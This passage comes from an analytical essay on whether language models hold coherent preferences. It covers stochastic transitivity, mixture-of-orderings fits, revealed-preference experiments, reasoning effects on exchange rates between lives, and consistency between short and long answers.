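| One ordering, with any errors that leave the better option ahead | At least 0.5 |
| Any mixture of orderings | At least 0.4 |

The first row is an instance of strong stochastic transitivity. If $p_{ab}$ and $p_{bc}$ are both at least one half, it requires

$$p_{ac} \ge \max(p_{ab},\, p_{bc})$$

Equal noise implies this condition because the gap between the kayak and the mug is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and a larger gap always means a higher probability. Moderate stochastic transitivity, in the second row, replaces the larger of the two probabilities with the smaller. (In He and Natenzon's version, $p_{ac}$ must exceed the smaller one unless all three are equal.) Weak stochastic transitivity only requires $p_{ac}$ to be at least one half. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that this is the same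 as requiring the majority preferences to be transitive. The last row follows from the limit on cycles, since 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4.

People often violate strong transitivity, and they can do so without having several value systems. In a 1969 experiment described by He and Natenzon, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates chose the larger rectangle 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Strong transitivity requires at least 85% in both cases. The inmates were all judging area, but some pairs were harder to compare.

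The small-improvement test checks for the same kind of violation. If Ruth always prefers the kayak with a paddle to the kayak alone, and picks the kayak over the horse 70% of the time, strong transitivity requires her to pick the kayak with a paddle over the horse every time. Someone who finds boats and horses hard to compare will still sometimes pick the horse. So violations of strong transitivity could come from several orderings or from one ordering with some difficult comparisons.

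### Seven models and four tasks

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young argue that language models contain several orderings. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. Two tasks had correct answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with human participants.

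Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. The prompts presented every pair in both orders and in four wordings, two of which assigned a role, such as a professional comedian. Randomly chosen letters replaced the usual "A" and "B".

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ordering with noise could explain the answers. They calculated each item's average win rate against the other 49, then fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' averages into a choice probability. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell as the gap widened. From this curve they simulated 1,000 data sets, each with as many comparisons as the real one. Chance produces some violations of strong transitivity even in the simulated data, so they tested whether the real answers violated it by more.

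They did in nearly every case. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order to check that pooling wasn't responsible. The excess appeared in all eight for every pairing of model and task they list. On the moral dilemmas, the typical excess ranged from 2.6 percentage points per triple of items for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was only 0.02 points.

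They then fitted a mixture. Each component $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$, a score $\theta_{ik}$ for every item and a probability $\alpha_k$ of simply tossing a coin:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

With one component and no coin tosses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The procedure allows up to five components but favours fewer. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights $\pi_k$ as an effective number of orderings, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$. This number is 2 for two equally common orderings and about 1.4 for a 90/10 split.

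| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |

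The fitting procedure didn't converge properly for four of these figures: DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo on jokes, Qwen 2.5 on moral dilemmas, and Qwen 3.6 on half-lives. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is also close to the maximum of five. When Chawla and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, it recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

The human answers to the moral dilemmas gave 2.57. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, gave priority to saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, gave priority to people such as doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4's single ordering resembled the first (rank correlation 0.68). The human data come from many people who actually disagree, so one would expect several orderings.

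Finally, Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra components improved predictions. They split the pairs into five groups and predicted all the answers for each group from the other four. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with or without coin tosses, and its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is good evidence that a single Bradley-Terry ordering misses some of the structure in the answers.

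### Unequal variances as a rival explanation

The study presents its results as evidence against random utility models in general, including the one Mazeika and colleagues used. It says that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this is true only under its narrower definition, in which the noise in every item's utility comes from the same distribution. Mazeika and colleagues keep the noise independent but give each outcome its own variance, so their model can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

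Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1, the horse 0 and the mug −0.1, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The Thurstonian formula gives these probabilities:

- kayak over horse: $\Phi(1/0.71) \approx 0.92$
- horse over mug: $\Phi(0.1/3.04) \approx 0.51$
- kayak over mug: $\Phi(1.1/3.04) \approx 0.64$

Strong transitivity would require at least 0.92 for the last pair. The mug's utility varies so much that even the kayak beats it only 64% of the time. There is only one central ordering, with the kayak first, the horse second and the mug third.

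He and Natenzon prove a result that shows how far such a model can go. Suppose a choice probability depends on the difference in utility divided by a distance $d$ between the options, and $d$ obeys the triangle inequality, so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Then the probabilities satisfy moderate transitivity, and any moderately transitive probabilities fit a model of this form. In the Thurstonian model, the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between two utilities. For the kayak $a$, the horse $b$ and the mug $c$,

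$$\frac{\mu_a-\mu_c}{d(a,c)} \;\ge\; \frac{(\mu_a-\mu_b)+(\mu_b-\mu_c)}{d(a,b)+d(b,c)} \;\ge\; \min\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{d(a,b)},\, \frac{\mu_b-\mu_c}{d(b,c)}\right)$$

The first step uses the triangle inequality. The second holds because a ratio of sums lies between the separate ratios. A Thurstonian model can therefore violate strong transitivity but not moderate transitivity, whatever its variances. This remains true if the utilities are correlated, as long as no two are perfectly correlated.

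The study's test counts against models with equal noise, including the Bradley-Terry model behind the Center for AI Safety's dashboard and the Thurstonian model in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which fixes every outcome's standard deviation at 1. The test doesn't reject the model in *Utility Engineering*. Rejecting that model would require more violations of moderate transitivity than chance would produce.

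The appendices of Chawla and colleagues don't fill this gap. Their simulated data use the same curve for every pair, and therefore equal noise. The column labelled MST in their table of results contains a "multiplicative cycle residual", not a measure of moderate stochastic transitivity. They give one example that a Thurstonian model couldn't produce. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. This is a majority cycle, but it is one example from 19,600 possible triples. If all three probabilities were above 2/3, a mixture of orderings couldn't produce it either.

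The predictions have the same limitation, because both models compared with the mixture were versions of the Bradley-Terry model. Extra components can have the same effect as a large variance. For city populations, two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked Denver third out of the 50 cities, while the largest component ranked it 41st. A Thurstonian model could give Denver a large variance without raising the variances of the other cities.

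The two descriptions make different predictions, though. If an ordering that puts Denver third has a weight of 0.4 and one that puts it 41st has a weight of 0.6, Denver should beat the 10th city and the 30th city about 40% of the time each. With a single bell curve, however wide, it should beat the 30th city more often than the 10th. Comparing these predictions on held-out pairs would be a fairer test of the mixture than another comparison with Bradley-Terry.

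Other results in the study suggest that having several orderings isn't the only cause of the violations. Gemma 4 had a single ordering on the moral dilemmas, but its excess was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for GPT-OSS, which had 3.86 orderings. On half-lives, OLMo had a single ordering and the largest excess listed, 7.7 points. The fitted model can't explain these violations, because a single Bradley-Terry component always satisfies strong transitivity, even with coin tosses.

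The letters used as labels might explain some of these violations. According to the published algorithm, the software draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording and order. If a model is biased towards the letter "Q", the item with that label gets an advantage in all of that pair's comparisons, and swapping the order doesn't remove it. Suppose a model has a single ordering, in which the kayak leads the horse by 1 logit and the horse leads the mug by 1. It would then choose the kayak over the horse with probability 0.73, the horse over the mug with probability 0.73, and the kayak over the mug with probability 0.88. A label bias of 1.2 logits towards the mug in the kayak–mug pair would lower the last figure to 0.69, which violates strong and even moderate transitivity. Buchanan and Foster found that random labels made little difference in their experiment with portfolios,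 so the effect may be small. Drawing new letters for every question would settle whether the labels are responsible.

### What the components could be

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model is a "parliament of thoughts", because it learns from millions of writers and many human raters with incompatible values. This fits well with the persona selection model. But several orderings also appeared on questions where values shouldn't matter. OLMo had 4.86 orderings for city populations, even though no group of writers believes that Denver is the third-largest city, and only 2.43 for moral dilemmas.

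Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual cases to "structured confusion" about particular items and the moral ones to a plurality of values. This is plausible, but the method gives the same kind of result for both, so we have to read the components to interpret them. The two orderings in the human data are easy to recognise as moral outlooks. It is harder to recognise one in Gemma 3's components, one of which spares pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers.

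Some of the mixture's components might also come from the prompts. The test of strong transitivity treated each wording and order separately, but the mixture used answers pooled across them. Half the wordings asked the model to play a role, so an ordering could belong to one of those roles.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise is another possibility. If something in the prompt or the sampled reasoning raises the utilities of kayaks, canoes and wetsuits together, the result looks much like a switch to a river lover's ordering. Thurstone's original model allowed such correlations, but Manuela Cattelan's review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that a model this general has more parameters than the comparisons can determine, so researchers have to restrict it. The data alone can't always distinguish two separate points of view from a continuous range between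 them.

The mixture equation assumes that each comparison first draws an ordering and then an answer, but for one-letter answers the software makes only one random draw, for the letter. If the probability of the kayak is 0.70, no step in the run chooses between the rider's ordering and the river lover's. Chawla and colleagues say that models behave "as if" they had several orderings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

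Models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, might actually draw one of several orderings for each response. An early sampled sentence could give priority to protecting children or to protecting doctors, and the answer would follow from that priority. Chawla and colleagues used only the final answers, but they suggest analysing the reasoning to see whether it matches the mixture's components.

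### Testing for a mixture without sampling

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) read the choice probabilities of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead of sampling answers. Each question described two wrongs, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and asked which was worse. Together, the wrongs violated seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care. The study used six groups of examples, from severe to mild, each in two orders, giving 12 sets per model and 60 in total.

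For each set, Wasson and colleagues tested whether the 21 choice probabilities fit a single ordering, in the sense of weak transitivity. They then listed all 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles and checked whether any weighted mixture of them could produce the probabilities.

A single ordering fitted 36 of the 60 sets, whereas a mixture fitted only 13, none of them from Gemini or Llama 4. More sets can fit a single ordering, even though one ordering is a special case of a mixture, because the test for a single ordering is weak transitivity, which is looser in some ways. If a model always picks the kayak over the horse and the horse over the mug, but splits 50/50 between the kayak and the mug, its majority choices fit one ordering. No mixture can produce these probabilities, because every ranking with the kayak above the horse and the horse above the mug also has the kayak above the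 mug.

This result counts against the idea that models generally choose as if they were drawing from a set of consistent rankings. But the test is so strict that probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 fail it, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is more than 1, although few people would call such a model incoherent. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the human study by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues that inspired the experiment, all 28 participants' choices fitted a single noisy ordering. But researchers have to estimate people's choice probabilities from repeated answers, so small violations can look like chance.

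When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted a mixture. Gemini was among the four, although none of its 12 sets had fitted one individually. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

Averaging a model's choices across wordings can make them fit a mixture of orderings even when the choices under each wording don't. If the choices under every wording do fit a mixture, the average will too, because a weighted combination of mixtures is itself a mixture. Suppose a model always picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over the mug and the mug over the kayak in one wording, and always makes the opposite choices in another. No mixture of orderings fits either set of choices, but averaging the two gives a 50/50 split on every pair, which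 a mixture fits perfectly. The same could happen when Chawla and colleagues pool eight versions of each question.

Raising the temperature has a similar effect. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, asked 20 open models to choose between gambles from five sets, each presented in six formats. At a temperature of 0.2, an average of 25.2 of the 30 combinations of set and format fitted a mixture, compared with 28.1 at 2.0. The number that fitted a single ordering hardly changed. When the temperature doubles, the probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 become 0.91, 0.91 and 0.85, and the new values pass the test. Adding noise could therefore make a model look more like a collection of coherent points of view.

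### Designs that could separate noise from mixture

Single answers from separate conversations are poor evidence, because a mixture shows most clearly in how answers within a conversation are correlated. Suppose a model picks the kayak over the horse 70% of the time and, in other conversations, picks a canoe over a pony 70% of the time. A researcher then asks both questions in the same conversation. If each conversation has one speaker, a river lover with probability 0.7 or a rider with probability 0.3, the model should pick both boats 70% of the time and both animals 30% of the time. If each answer instead varies independently, the model should pick two boats 49% of the time, two animals 9% and one of each 42%.

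The model could still give consistent answers because it reads its first answer and sticks to it. A researcher can test this by writing the first answer for the model. If a forced "horse" makes the pony more likely, but a forced answer with the same letter to a question about coffee mugs doesn't, the effect depends on what the answer was about. On the simulator view, the first answer has narrowed down who is speaking, so the result wouldn't show that the speaker was already a rider before the first question.

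Song and colleagues tried something close to this with 12 models, showing each model a record of its last ten choices before it made the next one. Out of 30 combinations, the number that fitted a single ordering fell from 22.7 to 11.1, and the number that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. If an early choice committed the model to one ordering, the record should have made it more consistent, so this is evidence against stable orderings within a conversation. But the record always listed the option with the higher probability, not a sampled answer. If a model used a second ordering 30% of the time, the record would rarely have followed that ordering.

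Adding a third option is another way to find out which outcomes move together. Buchanan and Foster note that the softmax formula fixes the odds between two options within one prompt, so the test has to compare a prompt with two options to one with three. Suppose a model splits 70/30 between the kayak and the horse, and we add a canoe that is just as attractive as the kayak. Under the Bradley-Terry model's extension to three options, the kayak and the canoe each get 41% and the horse falls to 18%. If the split instead comes from a mixture of river lovers and riders, the canoe takes half of the river lovers and no riders, so the shares are 35%, 35% and 30%. However, correlated noise can produce a similar pattern. Buchanan and Foster also found that adding even a clearly worse option shifts the odds, which neither account predicts.

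The most direct test of the persona explanation is to fix the persona. A researcher could read the choice probabilities for every pair under a set of named personas, and again with no persona. If the ordinary answers are a mixture of these personas, one set of weights should reproduce all of them:

$$P_{\text{ordinary}}(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\, P_k(i \succ j)$$

With 50 items, this gives 1,225 equations and only a few unknown weights, so a wrong explanation would be very unlikely to fit. Each persona's own answers should also come closer to a single ordering than the model's ordinary answers do. If the personas' answers violate strong transitivity just as much, switching between these personas can't be the main cause of the violations.

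## Whether fitted utilities predict what models do

A model's choices are answers to a questionnaire, whether they follow one ordering or several. Calling the utilities fitted to them "values" implies something about what the model does outside the questionnaire. It is reasonable to call a fitted utility a value to the degree that it predicts the model's choices in other formats, stays much the same when the model reasons before choosing, and guides what the model does.

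Whether a ranking guides action is the most important test of preference, because a factual judgement can pass the other tests. A model that knows Rome is larger than Milan will rank them the same way in a one-letter answer, in an essay and after long reasoning, but it won't act to make Rome larger.

Researchers can also use this standard to find out what an uneven split means. Suppose a model splits 100 pairs of items 90/10 and another 100 pairs 55/45, and a researcher then asks it to buy one item from each pair as a raffle prize. If it buys the favoured item in 85% of the 90/10 pairs and 53% of the 55/45 pairs, the choice probability carries information about how strong the preference is. Temperature can't explain the difference, because it was the same for all the pairs. If the model buys the favoured item 70% of the time in both groups, the splits show which item it prefers but not how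 strongly. If the figure is 50% in both, the splits describe only how the model fills in questionnaires.

### Models that have to do what they choose

In the original study, choosing the kayak had no consequences. Wang and colleagues made each of their 20 models name its choice on the first line and then carry it out.

In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 20 or 40 temperature conversions. The longer version was always twice the work. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, converting Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). At the same output length, most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, so they weren't just avoiding long answers. This difference was larger in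 more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't reason, though the second correlation could be chance ($p = 0.10$).

Another experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, nine of them from Quora. For the tenth, Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then worked backwards to 20 questions that would prompt similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the others. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically over 600 Elo points, which means the model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time.

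They also estimated how single features of a question affected the choice. The last column gives each estimate as the chance of choosing a question with the feature over a similar one without it.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
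| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

The last experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. Models favoured scientific and technical jobs and avoided real estate. The researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose. Models agreed less about these jobs than about the Quora questions. The typical correlation between two models was 0.5 to 0.6 for industries and 0.79 for question categories.

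More capable models also had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, so the trend described earlier appears when choices have consequences too. Wang and colleagues found the same correlations with six other measures of capability.

The leisure result is the best evidence here that a preference carries over from one format to another, because what models wrote freely predicted which questions they chose. Part of the effect may come from style, since a language model wrote the leisure questions and models prefer well-written prompts. What models did freely also depended on the format. When they could only write, 336 of 400 essays were contemplative, on themes such as memory and attention. When they also had a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

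Wang and colleagues call these preferences "revealed", by analogy with experiments in which people receive what they choose. People in those experiments have a reason to answer truthfully because they care what they get. Part of the dispute is whether 20 extra temperature conversions leave a model any worse off. The paper's main experiments also have no condition in which the same models only state a preference, so they can't show how well stated choices predict the ones that models carry out. They do show stable tendencies to pick some kinds of work over others, which matters to anyone who lets an AI agent decide what to do next.

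### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman asked whether a model's stated preferences could motivate it. They made 28 Thurstonian fits, one for each of seven models on each of four topics. All of the fits passed their threshold of 85% accuracy on held-out pairs, and the lowest accuracy was 88.9%.

The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness, if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided.

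If the preferred outcomes had motivated the models, those entries should have won clearly more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties. They won 51.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Other changes to the prompt did affect the work:

| Entry whose wins are counted | Entry it competed against | Share of wins |
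|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

So the models could do better work, and the judges could recognise it. The confidence interval is consistent with a small effect of utility, but one much smaller than the effect of changing "skilled" to "world-class". The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt that mentioned no outcome. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

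When the gap between the two fitted utilities was larger, the entry for the preferred outcome was no more likely to win. This mostly compares strong preferences with even stronger ones, because outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of a ranking are rarely close, so it isn't quite the raffle test. But if strong preferences have no detectable effect on the quality of the work, a 90/10 split can't predict that quality better than a 55/45 split does.

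Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. They did respond to harmful outcomes under the same competition framing, so they weren't ignoring everything the prompt said about consequences. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and a model trained this way can react to harmful text without believing that anyone will pay for the outcome.

The models may also have been acting professionally. A good translator does the same work whichever charity the client supports, and developers train assistants to do every task well. This alternative is serious because it would make the result compatible with real preferences about the outcomes. But the appeal for effort shows that the models weren't already doing their best. If a person cared about 1,000 lives and could write a better essay to save them, we would expect them to do so without the appeal.

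Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". This is a fair conclusion for these outcomes and tasks. It also shows why a good fit isn't evidence of motivation, since a utility function can predict 94% of a model's held-out choices without predicting how hard the model will work for what it chose.

Preferences can also affect behaviour in ways other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Together with the choices between tasks, this suggests that preferences show up more readily when a model selects or recommends something than in the quality of its work. Advice is weak evidence of motivation, because a model can recommend a charity just by reporting its judgement,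 as it would when naming the largest city in Italy. Refusing or choosing a task is better evidence, because the model then acts differently.

### Exchange rates after reasoning

The exchange rates between human lives are a good test of whether fitted utilities persist when a model reasons before answering. Mazeika reported that reasoning brought the rates much closer to 1 and said his team would add the results to the paper. The version presented at NeurIPS doesn't include them, so his description is the only source for the size of the change.

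The way Mazeika and colleagues calculate the rates suggests what might have changed. For each group $X$, they fit a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $b_X$ is the utility of saving one person from the group, and $a_X$ measures how much the number of people matters. Suppose $a$ is the same for two groups, $X$ and $Y$. Setting their utilities equal gives the numbers of people that the model treats as equivalent:

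$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

If $b_Y$ is 1.15 higher than $b_X$ and $a$ is 0.5, one life in $Y$ is worth ten in $X$. If $a$ rises to 2 and the difference between $b_Y$ and $b_X$ stays the same, the rate falls to about 1.8. Reasoning could therefore bring the rates closer to 1 because the model stops favouring some groups or because it gives more weight to the number of people. A one-letter answer may give too little weight to the difference between 500 and 600 people, and the formula turns this into a large gap between the value of individual lives. Publishing $a$ and $b$ with and without reasoning would show which explanation is right.

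If Mazeika's analogy with fast and slow thinking is right, the model's quick answers express values too. Alternatively, they may express no values and only be the start of a comparison the model hadn't finished. Which reading is right depends partly on whether reasoning affects the decision and partly on whether it leads to a stable answer.

There is some evidence that a model's reasoning affects its decision and doesn't only justify a choice it would have made anyway. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared models that gave their reasons before deciding a moral dilemma with models that gave them afterwards, when the reasons could no longer influence the choice. The models that reasoned first generally scored higher on the paper's measure of utility.

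But reasoning doesn't reliably make answers more consistent. In the portfolio experiments, Buchanan and Foster found that it generally made the choices of four small models more deterministic, with mixed effects on their risk aversion. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models whether to accept between €0.10 and €1,000 for putting up with an inconvenience. Reasoning consistently lowered the payment they required, but in a scenario about time it made the boundary between accepting and refusing noisier for all six models tested. If answers given without reasoning varied mainly because of doubt that reasoning could resolve, reasoning should usually make them more consistent.

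Answers that models give after reasoning also depend on the task they are doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* had five models make choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but rankings within a subject changed considerably, and exchange rates shifted between contexts by a median factor of 2.47. The same general patterns appeared when the models answered with a single token, so the dependence on context occurred with or without reasoning.

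The paper found a similar pattern when models chose between countries, such as which has cooler people or better "vibes". Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to context. Its choices differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, compared with 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 (8B). All five models favoured richer countries more when asked the plain question, with no writing task, than they did on average across the contexts.

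Reasoning can weaken some framing effects without removing them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that reasoning made models 10% to 14% less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical framings, but more sensitive to risk.

This evidence makes the fast-and-slow reading harder to defend for exchange rates. People's quick reactions count as values, or at least as biases, because they affect what people do when they act quickly. Equivalent evidence for GPT-4o would show it favouring the same groups in practical work, such as ranking patients for a waiting list without reasoning first. Without such evidence, it is simpler to treat the published rates as the product of an unfinished comparison. The reasoned rates aren't necessarily the model's real values, though, because they may differ between a news article and a school essay. The broad ranking of outcomes is much more likely to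 be stable than either set of rates.

### Short and long answers

Most chatbot requests need an answer longer than one letter. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether short and long answers express the same values. They used five families of small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both before and after post-training.

For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma decides whether to make her health status public. Telling people expresses values such as honesty and courage, while keeping quiet expresses privacy and independence. Nair and Wang used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to 301 values. For the long answers, they asked each model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then identified the values in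 each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it tended to appear.

The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, though post-training made them somewhat more consistent. Among long answers, values inferred from 5 arguments matched those from 10 or 20 less well than the values from 10 and 20 matched each other.

A weak correlation can have two causes. The values may really differ between formats, or the measurements may be too noisy to show that they are the same. If $\rho_s$ and $\rho_l$ are the reliabilities of the short and long measurements (the shares of their variance that aren't error), and the errors are independent, then

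$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_s\,\rho_l}$$

Two measures with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 would correlate at only 0.49 even if the underlying values were identical. Nair and Wang checked part of this by generating ten long answers to each dilemma at a temperature of 0.9 and comparing the values they expressed. OLMo's long answers agreed poorly with one another, so noise may explain most of the weakness of their correlation with its short answers. The order of arguments is also an uncertain guide to preference, because a writer may save the best argument for last even when told not to.

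Their method also shows how easily a fitted variance can be misread. Like the Thurstonian model, it gives each value a bell curve with a mean and a variance, but neither variance directly measures how unsure the language model is. In their method, the variance measures the researchers' uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks as they collect more decisions. The Thurstonian variance doesn't shrink in this way, because it describes how much the utility itself seems to vary.

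These models are small and several generations old, so the weak correlations may not hold for current models. The larger models in the original study were more consistent on its free-form questions, but answering those questions, such as by naming a favourite painting, is more like making a one-letter choice than writing twenty arguments is.

### People who don't act on their preferences

People also state preferences that don't guide what they do. Wang and colleagues cite work in economics on this gap, including a 2001 paper by John List and Craig Gallet on why hypothetical and actual valuations differ. Someone may say she values exercise but rarely go to the gym, and few people would conclude that she has no preference about exercise. One might ask why the same kind of gap should count against a model having preferences.

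The parallel between people and models holds in several respects. A single failure to act on a preference doesn't prove that a person or a model lacks it. Both can recognise a hypothetical question and answer it differently from a real one. Stated attitudes can also matter even when no action follows. One of the original study's authors argued online that a person who says he hates people from some country is worrying even if he never harms any of them. A model that talks to millions of people can likewise do harm just by stating its opinions.

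But when people don't act on a preference, we can usually find something that got in the way. The woman who skips the gym is tired, short of time or tempted to stay home. Her preference may still show in her regret, or in a visit to the gym when a friend offers her a lift. The writing experiments had no obvious obstacle. Writing a better essay had no known downside for the model, and asking for more effort was enough to get one.

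We also know that people want things, because they spend money, take risks and give things up to get them. When a person says one thing and does another, we can therefore try to explain the gap without doubting that they have motives. Whether a language model has such motives is the question at issue, so explaining a similar gap in its behavior as a failure to act on its values assumes that it does.

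A fairer comparison would give a model an easy way to act on its preference without being asked about it. An agent could plan hundreds of company outings, each with a list of activities that cost the same and suit the guests equally well. If it usually booked kayaking over horse riding, and did so more consistently when its questionnaire answers had split 90/10 than when they had split 55/45, the choice probabilities would have predicted its bookings.
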